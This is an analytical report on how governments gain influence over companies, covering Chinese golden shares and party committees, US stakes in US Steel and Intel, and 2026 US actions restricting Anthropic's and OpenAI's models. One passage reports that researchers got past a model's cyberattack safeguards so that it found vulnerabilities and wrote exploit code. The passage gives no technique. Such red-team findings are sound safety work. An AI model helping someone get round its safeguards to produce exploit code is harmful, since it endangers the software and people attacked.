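An entity under the regulator's investment fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, on 4 January 2023. People quoted in the NZ Herald said the purpose was to tighten control over content at the video site Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, at the same time. The Cyberspace Administration has a mid-level official of that name, who is probably the same person. The government was also discussing a golden share in Tencent. Even people who followed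 these deals closely were unsure what rights the government would gain from many of them.

The main uncertainty for AI safety is whether these subsidiaries have anything to do with the companies' models. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance's cloud business signed the Chinese safety commitments, but these accounts of the golden shares concern video, news and browsing. A director of Guangzhou Lujiao has no vote at another Alibaba subsidiary, so if a different company in the group trains the models and decides when to release them, the state's rights at Guangzhou Lujiao do not cover that decision unless the parent has agreed to something broader. This evidence does not show that the Chinese government "has a seat on Alibaba's board".

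### The American share in US Steel

The best-documented recent golden share is the US government's share in US Steel. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it in June 2025 after the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. As part of the deal, US Steel issued the government one share of a new type, Class G preferred stock, according to S&P Global. The share carries no economic rights.

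The US Steel golden share lets the government appoint one director and approve two more. Morrison Foerster's *Between the Lines of the U.S. Steel Golden Share* (2025) quotes James Brower, a lawyer at the firm, calling a direct right of appointment "extremely rare" for the federal government. US Steel also needs the government's written consent to cut the investment that Nippon Steel has promised, change its name, move its headquarters, close or idle plants, transfer production or jobs abroad, or buy competing American businesses. The Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing need consent too.

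Consent must come from Trump or his designee while he is president, and after that from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter names Trump personally, although the White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to "whoever the president is". Any action US Steel takes without the required consent is void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. This makes the veto stronger than a contractual promise, because the company has no power to act without consent.

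US Steel's charter is public, so anyone can read which decisions need the president's consent. The national security agreement behind it is not public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) notes, and much of what outsiders know about the agreement comes from the companies. On the published evidence, the American government has broader rights at US Steel than the Chinese state has at Weibo.

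In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close its works at Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people. The Trump administration vetoed the closure and the company complied, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. In practice, the veto compelled the company to keep running a plant it wanted to close. How much a veto can compel depends on what happens if the company does nothing.

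The Harvard comment welcomes the share and likens the government to a principal and the company to its agent. It argues that ordinary national security agreements set fixed rules, while a golden share lets the two sides discuss each decision as it comes up. This flexibility helps a government that cannot foresee what it will want, but it makes the arrangement harder for third parties to verify. They can check whether a company has followed a fixed rule more easily than they can find out what officials and managers agreed in private.

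### The European limits

Golden shares are more common in Europe, and many date from privatisations, when governments sold companies but wanted to keep a say in their future. The Atlantic Council cites Britain and Brazil, whose government can veto a takeover of the aircraft maker Embraer. The Chinese leadership intended a similar arrangement for its newspapers in 2013.

From 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down a series of golden shares because they discouraged investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital. In *Commission v France* (2002), it ruled against a share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine that let a minister refuse large shareholdings without stating any criteria. In *Commission v Germany* (2007), it ruled against a special law for Volkswagen that let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members to the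 supervisory board, more than ordinary company law would have allowed.

In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the court accepted Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. A minister could oppose the sale of strategic assets such as pipelines, and two government representatives on each board could ask the minister to annul decisions that conflicted with national energy policy. The court accepted these powers because the minister could act only on listed subjects and within short deadlines, had to give reasons, and courts could review the decision.

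Those conditions protected investors, but they would also help a foreign inspector. If officials have to give written reasons whenever they overrule a company, the inspector can ask to see them. The American share offers fewer such safeguards. The Harvard comment concludes that a court challenge to the share would probably fail, because the law shields the president's finding of a national security threat from judicial review.

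### Whom a state director serves

Directors owe duties to the company, regardless of who appointed them. China's Company Law, as revised in 2023, imposes duties of loyalty and diligence. Directors must avoid conflicts between their own interests and the company's, take reasonable care to act in its best interests, and keep its secrets unless authorized to disclose them. A director who breaks the law or the company's articles of association and causes the company a loss must compensate it. Delaware, where US Steel is incorporated, likewise imposes duties of care and loyalty on all directors, including those appointed by a particular shareholder.

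State directors usually have another employer. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the company's board. The Associated Press had described the seat as being for an "independent director". Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but under the letter he keeps the seat only while he remains a government employee, unless the president directs otherwise.

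A ministry might want an AI company to launch a new assistant before a national conference, and tell its director on the company's board to vote for the launch. If the director has read the test results and believes the model will embarrass the company, the law requires a vote against. But the director's salary and next promotion depend on the people who want a vote in favour.

In practice, a state director's duties to the company will often not clearly conflict with a ministry's instructions. If the ministry also renews the company's licences, pleasing it is in the company's interest, and the director can honestly argue that following the instruction is best for everyone. A company would also hesitate to sue an official whose agency regulates it. The Company Law makes a controlling shareholder jointly liable for instructing a director to harm the company, but a 1% investor would not normally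 count as one. Outsiders therefore should not expect these duties to keep a state director from following instructions.

A government with a veto can avoid the problem because shareholders are generally free to vote in their own interest. It can refuse consent for reasons unrelated to the company's welfare. At US Steel, different people hold the two roles. Shapiro sits on the board, while another Commerce official, William Kimmitt, decides on the president's behalf whether to consent. At Yidian Zixun, one official reportedly held both the board seat and the veto.

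What a state director can do depends as much on confidentiality rules as on voting rights. The law protects company secrets, so a director who sees a safety report in the board papers cannot pass it to a ministry without permission. A shareholder agreement can authorise the director to share information with the appointing body, and many private investors negotiate the same right. It is not known whether the Chinese state directors have this permission.

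### Four safety decisions

No Chinese AI developer has published the terms of a golden share in the company that builds its models, so the nearest test is to suppose that one accepted Weibo's terms. Those terms give the investor one director in three and vetoes over certain content decisions and certain financings. The table assumes that the stake is in the subsidiary that makes the decision, and covers only the investor's formal rights.

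| Decision | Could the state investor make the company do it? | Could it stop the company from doing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Yes, if the release counts as a content decision | No |
| Publish test results | No | Only if publication counts as a content decision |
| Admit outside evaluators | No | No |
| Report an incident | No | Perhaps a public statement, but not a private report to a government |

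The veto is most likely to cover the decision to release a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make the provider of a chatbot responsible for its output as online content, so a state investor could plausibly argue that launching one is a content decision. The argument is weaker for a model whose weights the company publishes for others to run. Given why the state bought these stakes, the investor would probably worry more about politically unwelcome answers than about answers that help with cyberattacks. The investor could also slow development by blocking a financing round meant to pay for a larger model.

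Weibo's terms would not allow the investor to force an early release. If its director pressed for one, the other two directors could outvote them. A consent list like US Steel's would be more dangerous in this respect. If an AI company needed official consent to suspend a service, as US Steel does to idle a plant, officials could keep a model online after safety staff had decided to withdraw it.

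It is unclear whether content rights cover the publication of test results. The rights at Tiexue and Yidian Zixun concerned what readers saw on the platform, and a report on how a model behaved under testing looks more like a corporate disclosure. But an investor that wanted to suppress a finding would have reason to read "content" broadly, and nobody outside the company could check the wording of the investor's rights. Those rights would not let the investor make an unwilling company publish anything.

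The documented rights have the least bearing on whether a company admits outside evaluators. Letting a laboratory test an unreleased model involves neither content nor financing, and in most companies the managers could agree to it without asking the board. If the board did vote, the other directors could outvote the state director. To keep foreign evaluators out, a government would have to use some other power, such as its rules on sending data abroad.

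The formal rights over incident reporting are similar. The investor might be able to block a public statement on the company's own platform, but nothing in Weibo's terms covers a confidential report to a regulator or a foreign government. The board seat could still greatly affect who learns of an incident. If managers bring a serious incident to the board, the state director learns of it at the same meeting as the other directors. An official with permission to share board papers could inform a ministry that afternoon, while the company might spend a week deciding whether to notify anyone abroad. A foreign government that had heard nothing therefore could not assume that Beijing was also unaware.

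## What a party committee does inside a company

The Party members on a company's staff form a party organisation under the Party's own rules, and the shareholders have no say in it. Someone could therefore trace every investor and read every golden share agreement and still miss the party organisation.

### When a company needs one

Article 30 of the Party constitution (published in English by China Daily, 2023) requires any enterprise with three or more full Party members to form a party organisation. New members, who are on probation for a year, do not count towards the three. The organisation is a branch at three members, a general branch at 50 and a committee at 100. The two higher thresholds come from other Party rules, including the *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, which the official news agency Xinhua published in January 2020. *"Informal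 Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Aifang Ma, 2024) gives the same numbers for private companies.

A higher Party body can approve a committee in a company with fewer than 100 Party members if it sees a need. A committee therefore suggests that the company employs many Party members or that officials consider the company important. The Party constitution gives a committee in a private company no more power over the business than a branch.

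The Party applies the three-member rule loosely. Some companies with enough members have no party organisation because nobody suitable will serve as secretary, or because employees have not transferred their membership from a previous workplace. Ma found that the Party has seldom punished such companies. Companies with fewer than three members can share a branch with their neighbours, and officials are likely to want this if a company publishes content or matters to the local economy. In Dezhou, Shandong province, six Party members from five internet companies formed a joint branch in 2020, so a search for any one company's own branch would find nothing.

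### State-owned and private companies

Two articles of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) concern party organisations. Article 18, which applies to every company, provides for a party organisation in line with the Party constitution and requires the company to supply the "necessary conditions" for its activities, but gives it no power over business decisions. Under Article 170, which applies only to companies that the state wholly owns or controls, the party organisation plays a "leading role" and discusses major questions of operation and management.

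A minority state stake does not bring a company under Article 170. The known state stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot fall well short of control, so both count as private for this purpose. Article 170 does apply to China Mobile, which signed the Chinese safety commitments.

Under the Party's regulations for state-owned companies, the party committee's leading role means that it must discuss important internal rules, such as an AI developer's rules for testing models before release, before the board or the managers decide on them. The chairman of the board is usually also the party secretary, and a general manager who belongs to the Party usually serves as deputy secretary. Committee members who sit on the board must carry out the committee's decisions. The board still takes the formal vote, but several of its members may already be bound to vote a particular way, whatever their duties to the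 company as directors.

The same list includes major matters of "safety in production". This phrase normally refers to industrial accidents, so it may not cover dangerous model capabilities. Each company draws up its own detailed list, and an outsider would need to see that list to know whether the committee considers model safety. The regulations also allow temporary party organisations in research and development teams. The higher body that approves such an organisation chooses its leaders.

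Article 33 of the Party constitution gives party organisations in private companies the tasks of implementing Party policy, overseeing the company's compliance with the law, leading the trade union, protecting the interests of all parties and promoting the company's "healthy development". It gives them no right to make company decisions or to discuss them before the board does.

A voluntary safety commitment fits awkwardly into this list because it is not a law. The party organisation of a private developer has a clear duty to object if the company ignores China's rules on generative AI, but not if the company skips a test it promised in Seoul, unless the Party has made that kind of testing its own policy.

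### Who the party organisation answers to

A company's party committee belongs to a hierarchy that extends beyond the company. The party constitution requires a lower body to report on its work to the body above it and ask for instructions. The election of a secretary needs the higher body's approval, and the higher body can transfer or appoint the leaders of the organisation below it when it considers this necessary. A lower body that thinks an order unsuitable may ask for a change. If the higher body insists, the lower one must comply and not disagree publicly, but it may take the matter one level further up.

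These rules could affect what outsiders learn about a safety dispute. If a higher party body backed an early release and the company's party committee thought the model unsafe, the committee could complain to higher levels of the Party but could not tell the public. Individual members also swear to carry out the Party's decisions and protect its secrets. The party constitution provides that higher bodies should not normally interfere in matters that belong to a lower one, but this offers little protection in a private company, where very few business decisions belong to the party organisation.

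Internet companies have their own branch of this hierarchy. According to Ma, their party organisations report to a county, city or provincial party committee for the internet sector, which the cyberspace administration of the same area leads. The committee's head is also director of that administration and a deputy director of the local propaganda department. The local organisation department, which handles Party personnel, supervises the internet-sector committee through another committee responsible for private firms and social organisations. Central party bodies can deal with the internet-sector committees only through their own local offices.

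Suppose the party secretary of an internet company in Hangzhou hears that its new chatbot has been telling users how to make a weapon. The secretary can report this to the city's internet-sector party committee. The head of that committee also runs the agency that regulates the company, so the regulator may know about the problem before the company files anything. An order to withdraw the chatbot could come back through the committee and the party secretary, without the agency having to publish a regulatory decision.

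The cyberspace regulator can influence a company in more than one way. At Weibo, a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration is behind the golden share, the agency supervises the news licence, and its local office heads the party committee for the sector. If Weibo changed a policy, an outsider would struggle to tell which of these had caused it.

The Party has published very little about the sector committees. The earliest that Ma found was in Shenzhen, in April 2018. Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Xiamen had them by 2020, and local party bodies set them up without issuing any documents or consulting the companies. Ma quotes a report in the state newspaper Economic Daily that by June 2021 all 31 provinces and provincial-level municipalities had one, as did nearly 80% of prefecture-level cities. A foreign government could not look up the committees' powers as it could a regulator's, and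 a company has no established way to appeal against them.

### Influence without a vote

Party guidance from 2012 suggested that private companies invite the party secretary to important meetings. A secretary who attends has no vote but learns what the managers are planning and can object before they decide. The managers know that the secretary reports to someone outside the company, so they may drop a proposal without anyone asking them to.

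Party organisations can also recommend Party members for important managerial and technical posts, though the board or the managers still make the appointments. Ma gives the example of 37 Interactive Entertainment, an online games company where 46% of senior managers belonged to the Party. It is hard to tell from such a figure how much the party organisation influenced appointments, because party organisations also recruit people who already have senior jobs. The online reading company Yuewen, for example, formed its party organisation seven months after the company was founded, and one of the organisation's first priorities was to bring the co-founder and chief editor into the Party.

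The clearest case of influence over staffing is Weibo. Party bodies in Beijing pressed it to create a party committee in 2015, and it placed Party members in content moderation, the jobs in which the Party has the strongest interest. AI companies have similar jobs, such as deciding which questions a chatbot refuses to answer, but testing for dangerous capabilities is a separate job.

The party organisation also carries information up to local officials, who can learn about employees' complaints, investment plans and moderation decisions without sending an inspector. Companies use the same channel to seek help, through the party secretary, with hiring difficulties, confusing policies or unfair competition. A company might therefore value its party organisation as a means of lobbying and be reluctant to limit what the secretary tells officials.

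Companies with party organisations find it easier to get bank loans and meet senior officials. Party organisations also recommend entrepreneurs for seats in China's legislatures and political advisory bodies. The security software company 360 Group formed its first party organisation in 2011. Its president, Zhou Hongyi, has sat on the national advisory body since 2018, although he belongs to one of China's minor parties rather than the Communist Party. In 2022 he proposed that cities build digital security services of the kind his company sells.

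The Economic Daily report said that party organisations covered all 722 internet companies that cyberspace administrations had listed as important, and that senior managers were the party secretaries in 76.7% of them, or about 554 companies. The full coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because the agencies that drew up the list were also responsible for party coverage of the companies on it. The figure for managers is more informative, but it could mean either that secretaries can bring the Party's wishes straight into business decisions or that managers can keep the party organisation from causing the business any trouble.

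Before 2012, party organisations often had little real influence inside companies. Ma cites the journalist Richard McGregor's account of managers who led their company's party organisation, repeated the leaders' speeches and put commercial interests first. Senior managers could bypass a party secretary who was not one of them. Ma argues that party organisations have gained real influence since Xi Jinping took power, mainly over appointments, recruitment and content.

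### Ma's survey of the top 100

Ma looked for party organisations at China's top 100 internet companies to see how widely they had spread. The companies came from a 2020 ranking by the Internet Society of China and the industry ministry's information centre, based on size, revenue, innovation, growth, influence and social responsibility. Ma checked each company's website for a party organisation and the year it began. Only 18 websites had this information, so Ma used other sites for the remaining 82 companies, then cross-checked the findings against news reports, especially on a Party news site and the portal Sohu.

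Ma found party organisations at 87 of the 100 companies. Eleven of those 87 were state-owned and so required to have one. Of the 89 private companies, 76 had one, or 85%. The survey recorded only whether a company had a branch, general branch or committee, so a dormant branch with three members counted the same as Alibaba's organisation, which had 3,300 members by 2018.

Of the 76 companies, 57 formed their first party organisation in or after 2013, soon after Xi took power. But 19 of those 57 were founded after 2012 and could not have done so earlier, so the companies founded before 2013 are a fairer test. There are also 57 of these, and 38 of them formed their first party organisation in 2013 or later, including Sohu, which was founded in 1998 and formed its own in 2014. That timing fits a campaign from above, but it would also fit companies that saw what the new leadership wanted and acted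 without being asked.

Ma found no public information about party organisations at the remaining 13 companies, though some may have had one. The highest-ranked of these companies was 39th. Few of them produced content, and one, the games company Kunlun, earned 70% of its revenue abroad. Ma concludes that officials push hardest for party organisations at large companies and at those that can shape public opinion, and that a company's activities matter more than its size.

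Evidence on what party organisations do inside companies is limited, but by 2020 having one was normal for a successful internet company. Of the nine private companies ranked between 91st and 100th, eight had one. These included a cleaning service, a cloud computing company, an online printer and a car rental business, none of which has much influence over public opinion. Finding a party organisation at an AI developer would therefore reveal little about that developer in particular.

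### Control or a show of loyalty

Ma found that companies form party organisations for different reasons. Some want to show loyalty, some do so after officials approach them, and some fear that officials will find them suspicious if they don't form one. Researchers disagree about whether these bodies give the Party control over companies or whether companies mainly use them to signal loyalty and carry on as before.

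Milhaupt and Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership alone is a poor guide to how a large company will behave, because both state-owned and private companies prosper through connections to the Party. In their account, the state cannot closely supervise the many managers of its own companies, so it controls them less than people assume. Private companies have weak legal protection and depend on officials' goodwill, which gives the state more influence over them than people assume.

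In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) tested this argument on company charters. In 2015 the Party told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, and a model text with ten clauses followed in 2017. The policy did not apply to private companies. Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for charter amendments made between 2015 and 2018, then read each amended charter to see which clauses it contained.

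About 90% of the state-owned companies and almost 6% of the private ones had amended their charters. Lin and Milhaupt concede that these figures are close to the 100% and 0% that ownership alone would predict. The differences between the clauses companies chose are more informative.

| Clause in the amended charter | State-owned companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
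| The company follows the Party constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| The company pays for party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the party committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Top executives also serve on the party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Managers consult the party committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
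| The chairman is also the party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Nearly all the private companies in the table accepted the symbolic clauses, but only a minority gave the party committee a role in decisions. The percentages cover only companies that amended their charters, so the 36.6% with a board consultation clause is about 53 companies, or roughly 2% of all private companies in the sample. Amendments were more common where a director or chief executive had held a fairly senior government or Party post. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that private companies mainly used the clauses to signal loyalty.

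More than three years after the policy began, about 13% of state-owned companies under the central government and 9% of those under local governments had not complied either. One difficulty was that a charter amendment needs two-thirds of the votes. At Tianjin Real Estate Development, the first attempt failed in January 2017, but a second passed almost unanimously in May.

*Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) describes the same campaign as an attempt by the Party to strengthen its control of listed companies. The two studies, both co-written by Lin, are compatible, because the Party may well have wanted control even though many private companies adopted only the clauses that conceded the least.

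The charter study's data end in 2018, so it does not cover the period since December 2019, when the Party and the government first called on private companies to set up party committees and carry out party-building. Charters also cannot show informal influence. A company with no party clause might still ask its party secretary's opinion before every important decision.

The two views lead to different predictions when the Party and the company disagree. If a higher party body wanted to delay a model that the managers wanted to release, a party committee with control could delay it. If the committee mainly signals loyalty, the managers might hold a study session on the leadership's latest speech, but they would release the model on schedule. Minutes showing that a plan changed after the committee discussed it would be strong evidence of control, but companies have no obvious reason to publish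 them.

The choice of secretary is easier to observe. It would suggest control if the higher body sent in its own secretary or rejected the founder's candidate, but not if it approved the founder's trusted deputy every time. Lin and Milhaupt argued for disclosing who holds both company and party posts in a comment letter to the US securities regulator. A US rule now requires some foreign listed companies to name the party officials on their boards.

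A researcher could also compare a company before and after it formed a party organisation, alongside similar companies that formed none. This would help separate the effect of the party organisation from other reasons companies obey. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the Chinese state plans the energy, computing power, chips and talent on which AI companies depend, and then lets the companies compete. A developer that needs a place in a state-backed data centre has good reason to please officials whether or not it has a party secretary. If companies without party organisations comply just as readily, the party organisation is probably not why companies comply.

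Close ties to the Party did little to protect Alibaba. Its party branch dated from 2000, and its founder, Jack Ma, was a Party member. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks the securities regulator had stopped the listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which had expected to raise about $37 billion. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba about 18.2 billion yuan, then a record, for monopolistic practices. Aifang Ma concludes that such connections stop protecting companies once the Party sees its core interests at stake.

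Alibaba's fine is hard to reconcile with either the view that party committees control companies or the view that they exist to show loyalty. If Alibaba's committee had controlled the company, it could have ended the monopolistic practices years earlier, without a public penalty. Either it lacked the power, or nobody above it had asked. If the committee was there to show loyalty, it did not spare the company the fine. The case is good evidence that strong Party ties do not always protect a company from Beijing, though foreigners sometimes assume they do. It does not show whether companies with such ties have fewer accidents or violations.

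On the available evidence, signalling explains the charters of private companies better than control does, at least up to 2018. The case for control is strongest at platforms such as Weibo, where the Party cares about what people read. Neither body of evidence covers a decision about testing or releasing an AI model.

### Party organisations at AI developers

Party organisations are best documented at the older technology companies. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has the long history just described. Baidu formed a party branch in 2005 and upgraded it to a committee in 2011. Both companies signed the Chinese safety commitments. A company has only one party committee but can have several branches, so the researchers who build the models might have their own branch. Ma does not describe such a branch at either company, or any role their party organisations played in AI safety.

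The Party's regulations give party organisations in the state-owned signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, a formal role in major decisions. In the parent groups, the party organisation considers these decisions before the board does. There is no public account of how either signatory's party organisation has used this role on a question of model safety.

Public studies do not appear to have established whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or StepFun has a party organisation, who leads it, or what it does. Ma's survey could not have covered most of them, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun date from 2023 and MiniMax from 2021. They are likely to have party organisations, because the rules set the threshold at three Party members and a company with several hundred employees very probably has that many. All five are in Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou, which had internet-sector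 party committees by 2020. It is not public whether those committees treat AI developers as internet companies.

A founder's Party membership is a limited guide to how active the party organisation is in their company. WireScreen reports that seven of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a February 2025 list were Party members. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. The profiles may have missed some members, and a founder outside the Party can still run a company with an active party organisation, as Zhou does at 360 Group.

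Zhipu is the easiest of the five to check. As a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong, it must publish its articles of association, so anyone can look for the clauses that Lin and Milhaupt counted. MiniMax is harder to check because its listed parent is a foreign company, and any party organisation would be in the Chinese business beneath it. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai as planned, its articles will become public too. A clause requiring its board to consult a party committee would be important evidence, but the lack of one would show only that the company had not made such a role formal.

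## State influence on AI companies outside China

Questions about who owns a company, who votes its shares, who appoints its directors and who can give it orders also apply to developers in San Francisco, Abu Dhabi and Paris. American companies have no party organisations, but the US government has bought stakes in dozens of companies since 2025. In June 2026 it also took two AI models off the market, although it owned no shares in the company that made them.

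### The stake in Intel

Most of the American stakes are in mining, metals and chips, according to *The updated list of Trump ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The stake in Intel, the chipmaker, is quite different from the golden share in US Steel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433.3 million new Intel shares, then 9.9% of the company. In return, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government gave $5.7 billion in factory grants, paid early, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chips, which comes to about $20.47 a share. A few days later, according to a further filing by Intel (2025), the department also dropped the project milestones attached to the grants, so the government became an owner but gave up conditions it had set from outside.

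In a press release on Business Wire, Intel described the government's 9.9% stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government must also vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board opposes. This helps the managers, because if every share is voted, a proposal the board opposes needs the support of about 55% of the remaining shares (50 ÷ 90.1).

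The exceptions cover the subjects a government would care about most. The government may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under it, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The agreement also discourages Intel from selling control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51% before August 2030, the government may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, valued the government's existing shares at about $24 billion in early November 2026, or roughly $55 each. At that price, a sale would let the government gain about $8.5 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell, but few boards would ignore that cost.

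(The 9.9% is out of date. Intel sold about 242 million new shares in August 2026, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026), which will have diluted the government's holding.)

These terms are public because Intel attached the full agreement to its filing. How the government obtained them emerged later. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department over the stake, and TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) traces a set of internal papers to that lawsuit. Citing WIRED, *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the papers indicate the department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

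The department could press Intel that hard because it controlled the grants, even before it owned any shares. Chinese news platforms that wanted licences accepted golden shares for much the same reason. In both countries, an estimate of the state's influence based only on its rights as a shareholder would be too low.

### Stakes in AI developers

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which builds AI models for chemistry and other sciences, in exchange for a minority stake of unspecified size. This is the closest the US government has come to owning part of an AI developer, though SandboxAQ does not compete with the makers of general-purpose models. The announcement did not specify what voting or other rights the department received.

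On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under the idea being discussed, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Later that month, Trump was still presenting it as a way to make the public rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested a version in which the leading developers would each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

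A 5% stake would be larger than the Chinese state's traceable holding in DeepSeek before November 2026. The fund's influence would depend on the agreement. It would vote with the managers and see no internal documents if the terms matched Intel's, while terms like those of the US Steel golden share would let officials block decisions that the holders of the other 95% wanted.

### Former officials on boards

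In June 2024, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency until a few months earlier, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. Anthropic has a similar but less direct link through Richard Fontaine, a former White House and State Department official who in 2025 became a trustee of the trust that elects some of its directors.

Neither man is a state director, because no government body had the right to appoint them and none can recall them. David Shapiro's seat at US Steel, by contrast, depends on his government job. But a foreign intelligence service would probably not find this very reassuring. Someone who has spent a career in the security services keeps friends there, remains bound by secrecy rules and may see the national interest as former colleagues do. These ties make cooperation easier, although they don't give anyone the power to order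 it.

The US Army created a more direct tie in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Reserve officers take orders only while on military duty, and the army described the executives' task as advising it on technology. If four executives of Chinese AI companies had accepted commissions in the People's Liberation Army, most American analysts would have counted it as state embedding.

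### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software. On 12 June the company received a government directive suspending access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

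The directive relied on export controls. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States, so export controls can apply to a chatbot's domestic users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

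According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It complied, but argued that the finding was minor and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the directive had not followed such a process.

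Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more harmless requests to be refused. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the relaxation.

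Anthropic announced four commitments when the models returned. It will give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Parts of this continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order. Still, officials can now expect to see more of Anthropic's unreleased models than the Intel agreement entitles them to see of Intel's plans, even though the government holds hundreds of millions of shares in Intel and none in Anthropic.

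### OpenAI's limited release

In late June, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and described its decision as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's position.

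Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 participating companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated only that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

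### A licensing system without a licensing law

All of this happened within weeks of the executive order of 2 June, which stated that it created no licensing requirement. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed the security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, for which developers could volunteer unreleased models. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have gone further, because courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing scheme with no basis in statute.

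The export-control directive avoided that obstacle by using a power the government already had. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so a company's best remaining arguments would probably be constitutional ones, which are also uncertain. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether model weights count as protected speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) sees only a narrow legal path to regulating models whose weights are public, so developers who publish their weights may be better protected than companies that run their models on their own servers.

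Critics who seldom agree on technology policy described the result in the same way. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a liberal think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a licensing system in disguise, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary in practice. The threat is an inference, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after a competitor lost its newest products in an evening, and that probably played a part.

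The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders still could not answer by October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

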